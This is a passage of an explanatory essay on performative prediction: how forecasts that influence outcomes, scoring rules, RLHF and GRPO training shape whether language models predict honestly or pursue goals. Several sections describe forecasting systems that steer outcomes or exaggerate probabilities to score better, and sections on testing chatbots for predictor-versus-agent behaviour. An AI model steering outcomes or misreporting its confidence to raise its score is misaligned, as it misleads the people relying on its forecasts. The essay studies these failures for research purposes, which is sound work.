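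Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2p. The stable forecast solves p = 0.6 + 0.2p, so it is 75%. To find the optimal forecast under the Brier score, we can put this chance into the formula p² − 2pq + q, which gives an expected penalty of

0.6p² − p + 0.6.

The penalty is lowest, at 0.183, when the forecast is p = 1/1.2, or about 83%, even though the true chance of heads is then only 77%. The honest forecast has a penalty of 0.188. Exaggerating adds 0.004 for the mismatch between the forecast and the true chance, but subtracts 0.009 by making heads more certain.

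Retraining leads to the stable forecast instead. Suppose the forecaster starts by announcing 50%, sees 70% heads, and announces 70% next time. She then sees 74%, announces that, and sees 74.8%, and her forecasts keep getting closer to 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles like this if the loss function meets certain conditions and small changes in the model have small enough effects on the outcomes. Otherwise it may never settle. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal forecasts are also close together.

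Without such conditions, a stable forecast can be the worst one available. Suppose depositors follow the newspaper so closely that the chance of a run is always exactly the announced chance. Every forecast is then honest and stable, including 50%, which has the worst expected Brier score, 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% both have an expected score of zero, so choosing the forecast with the best score doesn't settle whether to save the bank. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) similarly warns that methods for finding stable models can end at the one with the highest loss.

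### What proper scores reward

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), the example of a bank run has three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. The chance of a run after a forecast of p is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The expected log loss is 0.33 for forecasts of 10% and 90%, and 0.67 for a forecast of 60%. But a forecast of 97% leads to a 94% chance of a run and has an expected log loss of 0.25. The forecaster therefore scores best by making a run likely and overstating how likely it is.

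Oesterheld and colleagues show that this conflict is common. For every strictly proper score, they can construct a case in which the only honest forecast scores worse than a dishonest one. If outcomes respond to forecasts in a smooth way chosen at random, then under mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring list of five probabilities and the true list averaged 0.10. The cases were artificial, so this doesn't show how large the errors would be in a real market or election.

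Oesterheld and colleagues can design a score for yes-or-no events that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But the score has to make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near a half. The score would also still favour either the highest or the lowest of several honest forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in that model.

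Another approach is to update the forecast repeatedly, each time treating the latest outcomes as fixed. In the example with three honest forecasts, if a forecaster starts at 50% and keeps announcing the chance she last observed, her forecast will drift down to 10%. If she starts at 70%, it will drift up to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think this approach could be safer for AI systems, because the result is honest and the system doesn't choose it to get a better score. But what happens to the bank then depends on where the forecaster happened to start.

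### Accurate medical models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

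Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour, with these chances of surviving six months:

| Tumour | The model's forecast | Survival when everyone had radiotherapy | Survival after the centre adopts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Doctors often judge such models by discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate survivors from patients who die. A common measure is the chance that a random survivor had a better forecast than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here that chance rises from 0.65 to 0.75, although 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die. The model appears to have improved because the centre withdrew treatment from patients with poor forecasts.

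Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for these patients and only 20% survived. But it wouldn't show whether the change was good. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and new medication lowers their risk to everyone else's, its forecasts will also become miscalibrated. Its discrimination will get worse too, and a hospital that withdrew the model for that reason would harm its patients.

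van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old data and still calibrated after doctors start using it, it hasn't usefully changed anyone's treatment. Either doctors treat each group of patients as they did before, or the treatment they changed had no effect on survival. The proof covers a simple setting, with patients who differ in one yes-or-no feature and a past in which doctors treated everyone or no one. In simulations of this setting, harmful models with good discrimination appeared without extreme treatment effects, but the researchers used no patient data, so they can't say how common such models are in hospitals.

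They recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This directly measures the effect of using the forecasts, which discrimination and calibration cannot do.

### Breaking the link between forecast and outcome

Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw can remove the incentive to steer. The newspaper could toss a coin each month. On heads, it would seal the forecast in an envelope, then open and score it after the month was over. On tails, it would print the forecast and never score it. As long as the forecaster couldn't influence depositors in some other way, she would have no reason to frighten them, because the forecasts they read wouldn't be scored. Bob can't rebel against a sealed forecast, so the machine's sealed forecasts would be 99% accurate again.

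The drawback is that sealed forecasts predict only what will happen if nobody reads them. If a sealed forecast puts the chance of a bank run at 10%, the chance may be quite different after a newspaper prints it. Sealing also means withholding forecasts that might be urgent. If a weather service sealed half its hurricane warnings, those forecasts wouldn't affect the outcome, but people could die because they weren't warned.

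Training on outcomes that are already fixed doesn't have this drawback. A language model that learns to predict hidden words in existing text can't change those words, so training never rewards a guess for making itself come true. The same applies to a forecast about next week if engineers train on the forecast only after the outcome is known, and treat that outcome as fixed.

Commenters on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a 2019 post by John_Maxwell about an imaginary forecasting machine, disagree about how far this protection extends. Lukas Finnveden agrees that a model probably won't search for self-fulfilling forecasts if engineers train it only on data it can't affect and then stop training it. But if they keep training it where its forecasts affect the results, he expects training to favour a model that finds such forecasts, because they come true. John_Maxwell replies that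 training only fits the model to a set of situations and outcomes, and that the model has no information about what it is about to predict.

Forecasts can become self-fulfilling even if the machine making them isn't rewarded for this. In the same discussion, Abram Demski imagines someone who often asks the machine what he will do and tends to do what it predicts. His behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make him more regular again. Each outcome is fixed by the time the machine learns from it, but earlier forecasts helped produce it, as they did when the bank forecast drifted from 70% to 90%.

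*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists other ways steering can arise without training that directly rewards it. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or a habit learned from historical data might carry over to situations where the model has influence. Competition can also select for steering, since newspapers that hire whoever has the best record will tend to hire the forecaster who announces 99%.

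### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own remedy starts with the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers extra care, so 20% die, while a forecast of 20% doesn't, so 90% die. Neither forecast matches the resulting death rate, and ordinary training would keep moving the forecast back and forth across 70%. The best-scoring forecast, with an expected log loss of 0.44, is exactly 70%. This is the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care, so 90% of these patients die.

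The hospital could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the treatment with the lower predicted risk. But a single forecaster would still have a reason to lie. If she honestly reports a 20% risk of death with extra care and 90% without it, the hospital gives extra care and her expected log loss is 0.50. If she instead reports 95% with extra care, the hospital withholds it, and her honest 90% forecast has an expected loss of only 0.33. Nobody can check the 95% because the patients don't get extra care. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric score can prevent this when one forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so it can be used without specifying which ones are good.

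Hudson adds a second forecaster and gives each one its own score minus the other's. Deaths are easier to predict at a rate of 90% than at 20%, but they are easier for both forecasters, so neither gains by steering the hospital towards the higher rate.

Suppose both forecasters claim that 95% would die with extra care. The hospital withholds it, and they tie. If one of them switches to the honest 20%, the hospital gives extra care, because it uses the more hopeful forecast for each treatment. Her expected log loss is then 0.50 and her rival's is 2.41, which puts her 1.91 ahead. Exaggerating a treatment's benefits doesn't help either, because the hospital would try the treatment and an honest rival would score better.

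Hudson's main theorem covers two or more forecasters and any number of actions. The forecasters are in equilibrium when none of them can improve her expected score by changing only her own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong, because honesty about them doesn't lower a forecaster's expected score but needn't raise it either. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scores, only this kind of zero-sum competition can produce the result.

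The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If two competing forecasters both wrongly believe that extra care is useless, neither has a reason to correct the other. Hudson tested a milder version in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, by training models whose two competing forecasts differed slightly. These models still became more accurate, and the simulated user ended up better off than with models trained without competition. The models trained without competition predicted the outcome of the chosen action more accurately, because they had learned to influence the choice, but their forecasts were worse across all eight actions.

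The conditions also have to describe the actions in enough detail. In another of Hudson's examples, a diner asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what she would order. A forecaster could then predict that she won't enjoy her meal, which might lead her to order something cheap. The hospital would have the same problem if "extra care" could mean either an hourly visit from a nurse or a bed next to the nurses' station, and the staff chose between them after reading the forecast.

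## Checking what training rewarded

The newspaper's forecaster had a reason to cause a bank run because of how her employer scored her. Training has a similar effect on a neural network, because it adjusts the network step by step towards outputs that do better on some measure. Anyone who knows the measure can work out which outputs would do best and whether they would be honest probabilities.

Engineers usually train a language model on at least two measures. They first train it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, which produces a base model. They then post-train it on instructions, people's preferences or rewards until it behaves like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continues them as a document,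 with George W. Bush's name followed by the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and other scraps of web pages. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, responds as if to a question, giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and then stops.

### Two objectives for one network

Suppose that when people ask on a forum how to get red wine out of a carpet, 50% of the replies are "No idea", 30% are "Cold water and salt" and 20% are "Buy a new carpet". A network trained to minimise log loss on these replies does best only by giving them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its average log loss is then 1.03, the entropy of the replies.

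Suppose engineers train the same network on a reward. The network writes its own reply, and raters give it 1 for "Cold water and salt" and 0 for either of the others. Its expected reward equals the probability that it writes the useful reply, so it does best when that probability is 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. A more accurate reward wouldn't prevent it, because any probability on a second-best reply lowers the expected reward. They cite studies of translation, summarisation and computer code in which models trained on a reward produced less varied text.

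Engineers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer. The reward model is a predictive model, because each person's choice is a label. Engineers then train the language model to maximise

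expected reward − β × (Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base model),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The best probability for each reply is

base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0.5, the useful reply gets a weight of 0.3 × e² = 2.22, and the others keep their weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 2.92 gives the middle row of this table.

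| | "No idea" | "Cold water and salt" | "Buy a new carpet" | Expected reward | Reward minus penalty | Log loss on the forum's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Best with the penalty | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 1.50 |
| Always the top reply | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | Infinite |

The model in the middle row predicts the forum less accurately than the base model does, but it still reflects what people write there. "No idea" remains two and a half times as likely as "Buy a new carpet" because both get the same reward.

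### Whether a good reply has a label

Korbak and colleagues argue that training with this penalty is better understood as Bayesian inference than as the pursuit of reward. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula above does the same, with the base model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the strength of the evidence.

For example, suppose a forum moderator approves 74% of the replies that suggest cold water and salt, and 10% of the others. Of every 100 replies, she approves 5 that say "No idea", 22 that suggest cold water and salt, and 2 that say to buy a new carpet. These make up 17%, 76% and 7% of the 29 approved replies, which match the probabilities in the middle row. So the model that got worse at predicting the forum's replies is an ideal predictor of the approved ones, with a log loss of 0.69 on them, compared with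 1.14 for the base model.

If this moderator exists, the model's output has a label, since anyone can look up which replies she approved. But engineers usually choose β to make the assistant behave well, not to match a moderator's measured habits. Halving β to 0.25 would describe a moderator who is 55 times as likely to approve the useful reply as either of the others, instead of 7 times, and nobody would check which ratio matched a real moderator's approvals.

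The type of condition matters too. Korbak and colleagues also consider an assistant that must never swear. Its target distribution assigns zero probability to every text with a swear word and rescales the rest. Anyone can check whether a text contains a swear word, so it is clear which texts count when checking a forecast of the next text without one. A forecast of the next *good* text is much harder to check. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which raters agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time, and they accept that such disagreement casts doubt on whether the reward has a ground truth.

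They also point out that training on reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, whereas other methods that match a target distribution work well without maximising a reward. This is a good reason to describe the training as matching a distribution, but matching a distribution doesn't make the result a prediction. Someone may simply have chosen the distribution, as the game designer did for the heights of imaginary townspeople.

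The formula also describes only the end point of ideal training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that such results are "only suggestive" of what happens in practice. It reports that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model.

### What post-training does to predictions

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models of the time, such as Llama 2, with assistants made from them using RLHF. On nine collections of text, the assistants were consistently worse at predicting the next piece of text. This was true even of conversations with chat assistants, which are much closer to what the assistants had been trained to write than web pages or scientific papers are. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on each collection, and the assistants still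 did worse. The skill was therefore not easy to recover, although longer retraining might have brought it back.

When writing their own text, the assistants gave the likeliest next piece an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text by people, their predictions were about as uncertain as the base models' or slightly more so. The assistants' replies to the same prompt also shared long passages. In 100 replies to each prompt, the most common run of ten pieces of text appeared in about 60 on average.

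Li and colleagues suggest that a system writing a long, coherent answer has to make its own next steps predictable, while a predictor of other people's text has to allow for everything they might write. They think this conflict between acting and predicting may be fundamental. The idea is plausible, but comparing finished models can't rule out a training method that avoids the conflict.

Post-training can also affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by asking a model each question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. In more than 650 experiments with trivia and mathematics, base models that answered directly, even the smallest,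 were nearly always well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by looking at what log loss would reward. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a large set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Leaving aside the loss from the exact wording, its average log loss on these questions is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

Lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, so a well-trained base model should already have this lower confidence.

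To make the correction, the model has to lower the probability of every wording of its most common answer, beginning with the first word. It can do that only if the question alone gives it enough information to estimate how often it will give that answer. This is easy for the capital of France but hard for a long calculation, where the answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. The theory therefore doesn't predict calibration when a model reasons step by step, and base models that did so on mathematics problems were underconfident. For example, 30 of 50 attempts might reach the right total while the other 20 give different wrong answers. The model's confidence is then 60%, even though its most common answer on such problems is nearly always right.

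Part of this explanation is still a conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its log loss, but they have only weaker results for the claim that training finds every easy correction. To test the explanation, they also trained small add-ons to five sizes of one base model to predict the spread of the model's answers from the question alone. The models were better calibrated in the settings where the add-ons predicted this well.

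Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on example answers still uses log loss, so the miscalibration seems to come from the measure used in post-training rather than from further training itself. But miscalibration doesn't prove that a reward shaped a model, because base models reasoning step by step were miscalibrated without any reward.

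Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied a different loss, that of the ability to express a view that training didn't favour. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a scale of cultural values, such as collectivism and individualism. For each of six scales, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. The copies soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they became worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly told to. This decline was greater when the penalty for diverging from the base model was weaker.

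A small difference in reward can cause a large difference in probability. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and their rewards are 0.55 and 0.45 because a slight majority of raters prefer the first. By the formula above, a β of 0.05 gives the first answer a probability of 88%, and a β of 0.01 gives it 99.995%. The model then gives the first answer far more often than raters preferred it, so anyone who took its answers as a forecast of public opinion would be badly misled.

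When the copies failed to give the other side's answer, they usually also failed the simpler test of saying which of the two answers matched a described view. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Extra training on the simpler test restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the model's usual preference in place, so an assistant may be able to have firm habits and still represent other people's views.

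Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial assistants. They produced the effect by training with log loss on example answers from only one side, so the model was accurately predicting its training data. Log loss rewards matching whatever text engineers supply, and that text may not represent the people whose views someone later wants to forecast.

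### When the reward is a proper score

Checking whether training used log loss or a reward isn't enough to tell a predictor from a policy, because engineers can use a proper score as the reward. Suppose a model reads the news and writes "0.7" for the chance that a bill will pass. Its reward is minus the Brier score, so it gets −0.09 if the bill passes and −0.49 if it doesn't. The model writes its own output and learns from a reward, as a chess program does, but it gets the highest expected reward by giving its best estimate of the probability.

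Distribution collapse does no harm here. If the evidence supports 70%, the best policy is to write "0.7" every time. That policy puts all its probability on a single piece of text, but "0.7" still implies a 30% chance that the bill will fail.

A reward can even give a network the same average lesson as a label. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a system that gives each option a probability, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and receives 1 minus the option's probability if it is right and 0 minus that probability if it is wrong. A right answer picked with probability 0.9 earns only 0.1, and a wrong one costs 0.9. Let pₐ be the probability of option a, let cₐ be 1 if the option is right and 0 if it isn't, and let ∇ stand for the slope as the network's parameters change. The average update is then

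Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇Σ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The first step holds because p∇ln p = ∇p. The final sum is the Brier score, so on average the reward moves the network toward a lower one. According to the paper, a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one should make the model overconfident, for the same reason the weather forecaster overstated the chance of rain. The paper recommends training directly on the label when it is known, because picking options at random adds noise. A reward is more useful when someone sends a message to one department and learns only whether that department was the right one.

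Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter language model. The model read news headlines and gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the best trained version had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices. The researchers showed the model each training question only once, because on a second pass it tended to learn the outcomes themselves.

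A single outcome is also a noisy training signal. If an event with a 30% chance happens, training rewards whatever reasoning led to a high probability. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that this can encourage a model to rationalise outcomes. Training on many questions should reduce the problem, since events with a 30% chance usually don't happen.

### How a routine step can spoil a proper score

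The training method can change what a proper score rewards. Many engineers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several outputs for the same question and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation can turn a proper score into an incentive to exaggerate.

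Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and the model's two forecasts are 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, their rewards are −0.09 and −0.04, so the higher forecast is 0.025 above the average. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.64, so the higher forecast is 0.075 below the average. Its expected advantage is

0.7 × 0.025 − 0.3 × 0.075 = −0.005,

and training correctly favours 0.7. The standard deviations in the two cases are also 0.025 and 0.075. After dividing by them, the higher forecast gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected advantage is now 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training pushes the forecast up. The large penalty for being confident and wrong has disappeared, and the same calculation favours the higher of two nearby forecasts whenever the event is more likely than not.

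Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the standard method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they left out the division, only 7.9% were in those ranges. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem for questions with any number of outcomes. The division has the same effect as dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of the rewards when that outcome happens, then rescaling the results. Depending on those spreads, it can exaggerate the forecasts, flatten them or shift probability from one outcome to another. In the paper's experiments, it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

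The penalty for moving away from the base model can also interfere with a proper score, because the model has to balance forecasting honestly against staying close to its old forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, left out both the penalty and the division. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, on 7,076 questions about news events, with five different proper scores as rewards, and tested them on 965 other questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies.

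| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Extra weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Extra weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204. Training with each of the five rewards improved on the original model. In theory, the same forecast maximizes all five rewards, so the differences in results come from what happens before training reaches that forecast. The full comparison used one training run per reward, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

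### Forecasters that also act

Ye and colleagues trained a model to forecast events by searching for its own evidence. At several dates before each event, the model chose search terms, read news articles published by that date and gave a probability for each outcome. They scored these probabilities against what happened. The search terms are actions without labels, but the probabilities are a forecast, so a policy can also produce predictions.

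They divide the system's expected shortfall into a part caused by missing evidence and a part caused by misreporting what the available evidence supports. Suppose the articles the system found support a 60% chance. In half of such cases, everything published by that date would have supported 80%, and in the other half 40%. Under the Brier score, the missing evidence adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected loss. Reporting 70% instead of 60% adds another 0.1² = 0.01. A better search could remove the first loss, and reporting 60% would remove the second.

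Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771 and 0.680. These scores add up the squared gaps for every outcome, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. Ye and colleagues also had one version of the model read the evidence another version had found, and concluded that both searching and reporting had improved.

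*FutureWorld* (2026) uses the Brier score to train forecasting agents on live events, and reports that the agents improved over eight days. Forecasts of live events, unlike forecasts of past ones, could affect the outcome.

A model can influence its score more directly when it has to forecast whether its own answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

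c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is needed because, with the Brier score alone, the model could give an answer it was sure was wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. That would be like the runner who sat on a bench to make her forecast come true.

With both terms, a model whose answer has a chance p of being right does best by stating q = p. Its expected reward is then

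p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward would be 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

This reward produced a calibration error of 0.03 on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. A reward based on correctness alone produced an error of 0.37. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On mathematics problems, the calibration errors were 0.10 and 0.26. On six sets of questions unlike the training questions, the average errors were 0.21 and 0.46, so this reward still did much better, but its error was large. A proper score makes honesty the best strategy on the training questions, but that honesty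 may carry over only partly to other questions.

In this experiment, Damani and colleagues asked the base model to write down its confidence and measured a calibration error of 0.53. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated, but they counted how often a model gave each answer. Both results can be true because predicting text trains a model's probabilities for answers without training it to describe those probabilities in words.

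Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward could give the same answer in several responses but state a different confidence in each. So they measured confidence by how much repeated answers agreed in meaning. Besides rewarding correctness, they rewarded right answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. For a version of Llama, this lowered the average calibration error over four sets of questions from 0.173 to 0.108.

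The model became better calibrated, which helps anyone deciding when to trust it, but part of the improvement came from changing the answers whose confidence was being measured. For example, if the model gave the same wrong date in 45 of 50 attempts before training, its confidence in that date was 90%. After training, its wrong answers might be spread over a dozen dates, none with high confidence.

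## Testing whether a system predicts or pursues a goal

Outsiders seldom know exactly how a company trained its system, and most chatbots have learned from both text prediction and rewards. People therefore can't tell from the training alone whether such a system predicts or pursues a goal, so they have to test how it behaves. This is difficult because engineers can make even a purely predictive model behave like an agent, a system that chooses its actions to reach a goal.

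### Asking what a successful agent would do

The usual way to turn a predictive model into a policy is to have it predict what a capable agent would do next, and then do that. A model that predicts grandmasters' chess moves becomes a chess-playing policy when someone plays the moves it predicts. If engineers start each training game with a label giving its result, they can start a new game with the label for a win, and the model will predict the moves of a player who goes on to win.

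*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two reasons why an agent simulated by a predictive model can act badly even if the model predicts its training data perfectly.

A predictive model used to choose actions can treat its own actions as evidence about facts it never saw. Suppose an expert trader has private information about whether a stock will rise. She buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and always profits. A model trained on her trades, but not on her private information, correctly learns that a profit follows whenever she buys. When the model trades for itself, it has to guess, and it buys or sells with equal probability. It still predicts a profit every time, as if its guesses reflected her private information, but it will lose money on half its trades.

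Douglas and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion, a term from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. In their example, someone asks a language model who wrote a research paper, and the model guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text the model is continuing, so it may go on as if Maxwell were the author.

The model's other fault is that it picks actions as if its later choices will be as poor as the average choice in its data. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses. If the first card is a heart, the player has a 50% chance of winning whatever she plays next.

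Suppose the training data come from players who chose every card at random. Half of them started with a diamond, and a quarter of those went on to play two more, so 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of all players started with a diamond and won. Another 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 started with a heart and won. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is therefore

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3.

A model that imitates winners will start with a heart two-thirds of the time, which accurately predicts the winners in its data but is a poor way to play. When it starts with a diamond, it will play two more, because every winner who started that way did so. Its overall chance of winning is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, although it could win every game by always starting with a diamond.

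Retraining the model on its own actions reduces both faults. The trading model would learn that its own purchases often lead to losses. In the card game, suppose engineers record many games played by the model and retrain it on the ones it won. Half of those wins started with a diamond, so the retrained model starts with a diamond half the time. Two more rounds of retraining raise that share to two-thirds and then four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that for games of a fixed length that end in a win or a loss, repeated retraining leads to the best possible play, provided the model starts out giving every action some probability. This method resembles DAgger, which also trains a program in the situations it reaches, but DAgger needs an expert.

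They tested the remedy on two small models. One learned to open a padlock with 15 switches from the games of experts who knew the full code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, but the other five changed, so the model could only guess them. Since the experts never set a switch wrongly, the model predicted that its own guesses would be right too. Retraining reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predicted and true chances of success from 1.39 to 0.18. It found the code in 17% of attempts, compared with 16% before, so the retraining mainly corrected its overconfidence.

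The other model played noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of retraining, the model's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. But the measure of the second fault, which is how far the model's play changes when someone asks it to win, didn't fall steadily. When the model moved first, the measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The proof guarantees a fall only in the long run, so this result doesn't contradict it, but the evidence that retraining cures the second fault is weaker than the evidence that it cures the first.

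Either fault is a clue that a system is predicting someone else's behaviour. The absence of both is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because post-training often includes the model's own outputs, which may have removed the faults.

### Giving the system information about other assistants

One way to test for prediction is to tell the system what most helpful assistants do and see whether its behavior changes to match. Suppose a chatbot ends 20% of its replies with a summary, and a tester shows it convincing evidence that 80% of helpful assistants do so. If the chatbot is predicting what a helpful assistant would write, it should start adding summaries much more often, but if it is trying to help its reader, it should still add one mainly when the reader needs it.

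An agent would probably change somewhat too, because what other helpful assistants do is evidence about what helps people. So the test works better for comparing systems than for classifying one. If one chatbot goes from 20% to 75% and another only to 35%, the first looks more like a predictor. The system also has to treat the information as true, since even a pure predictor wouldn't respond to a survey it treated as made up.

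Another test is to fill the prompt with examples of the chatbot answering badly and then ask a new question. An agent that is trying to help should still answer well, but a predictor may answer badly because the prompt looks like the record of a bad assistant.

Suppose the predictor starts out 99% sure that the assistant it is predicting is a good one. Good assistants get 5% of answers wrong and bad ones get 50% wrong. After three wrong answers, the odds of a good assistant against a bad one are

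99 × 0.05³ to 1 × 0.5³,

or about 1 to 10. The predictor's chance of giving a wrong answer next has risen from about 5% to 46%. If post-training had made it far more certain that the assistant was good, three examples would hardly have moved it, and it would have looked like an agent. An agent might also give a fourth wrong answer if it thought the user was playing a game and wanted one.

Testers can also check whether a system's replies reflect the habits of many assistants or of one. Suppose one in 100 helpful assistants would answer a certain question with a joke. A predictor of helpful assistants should joke about 1% of the time, whereas an agent is more like a single assistant, who most likely never jokes. The tester needs many replies to see the difference. A predictor has less than a 1% chance of producing no jokes in 500 replies. Neither result is conclusive, because some agents also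 have a reason to vary their actions, like the guard who has to inspect servers at random, and training on a reward can remove rare replies from a model that began as a predictor.

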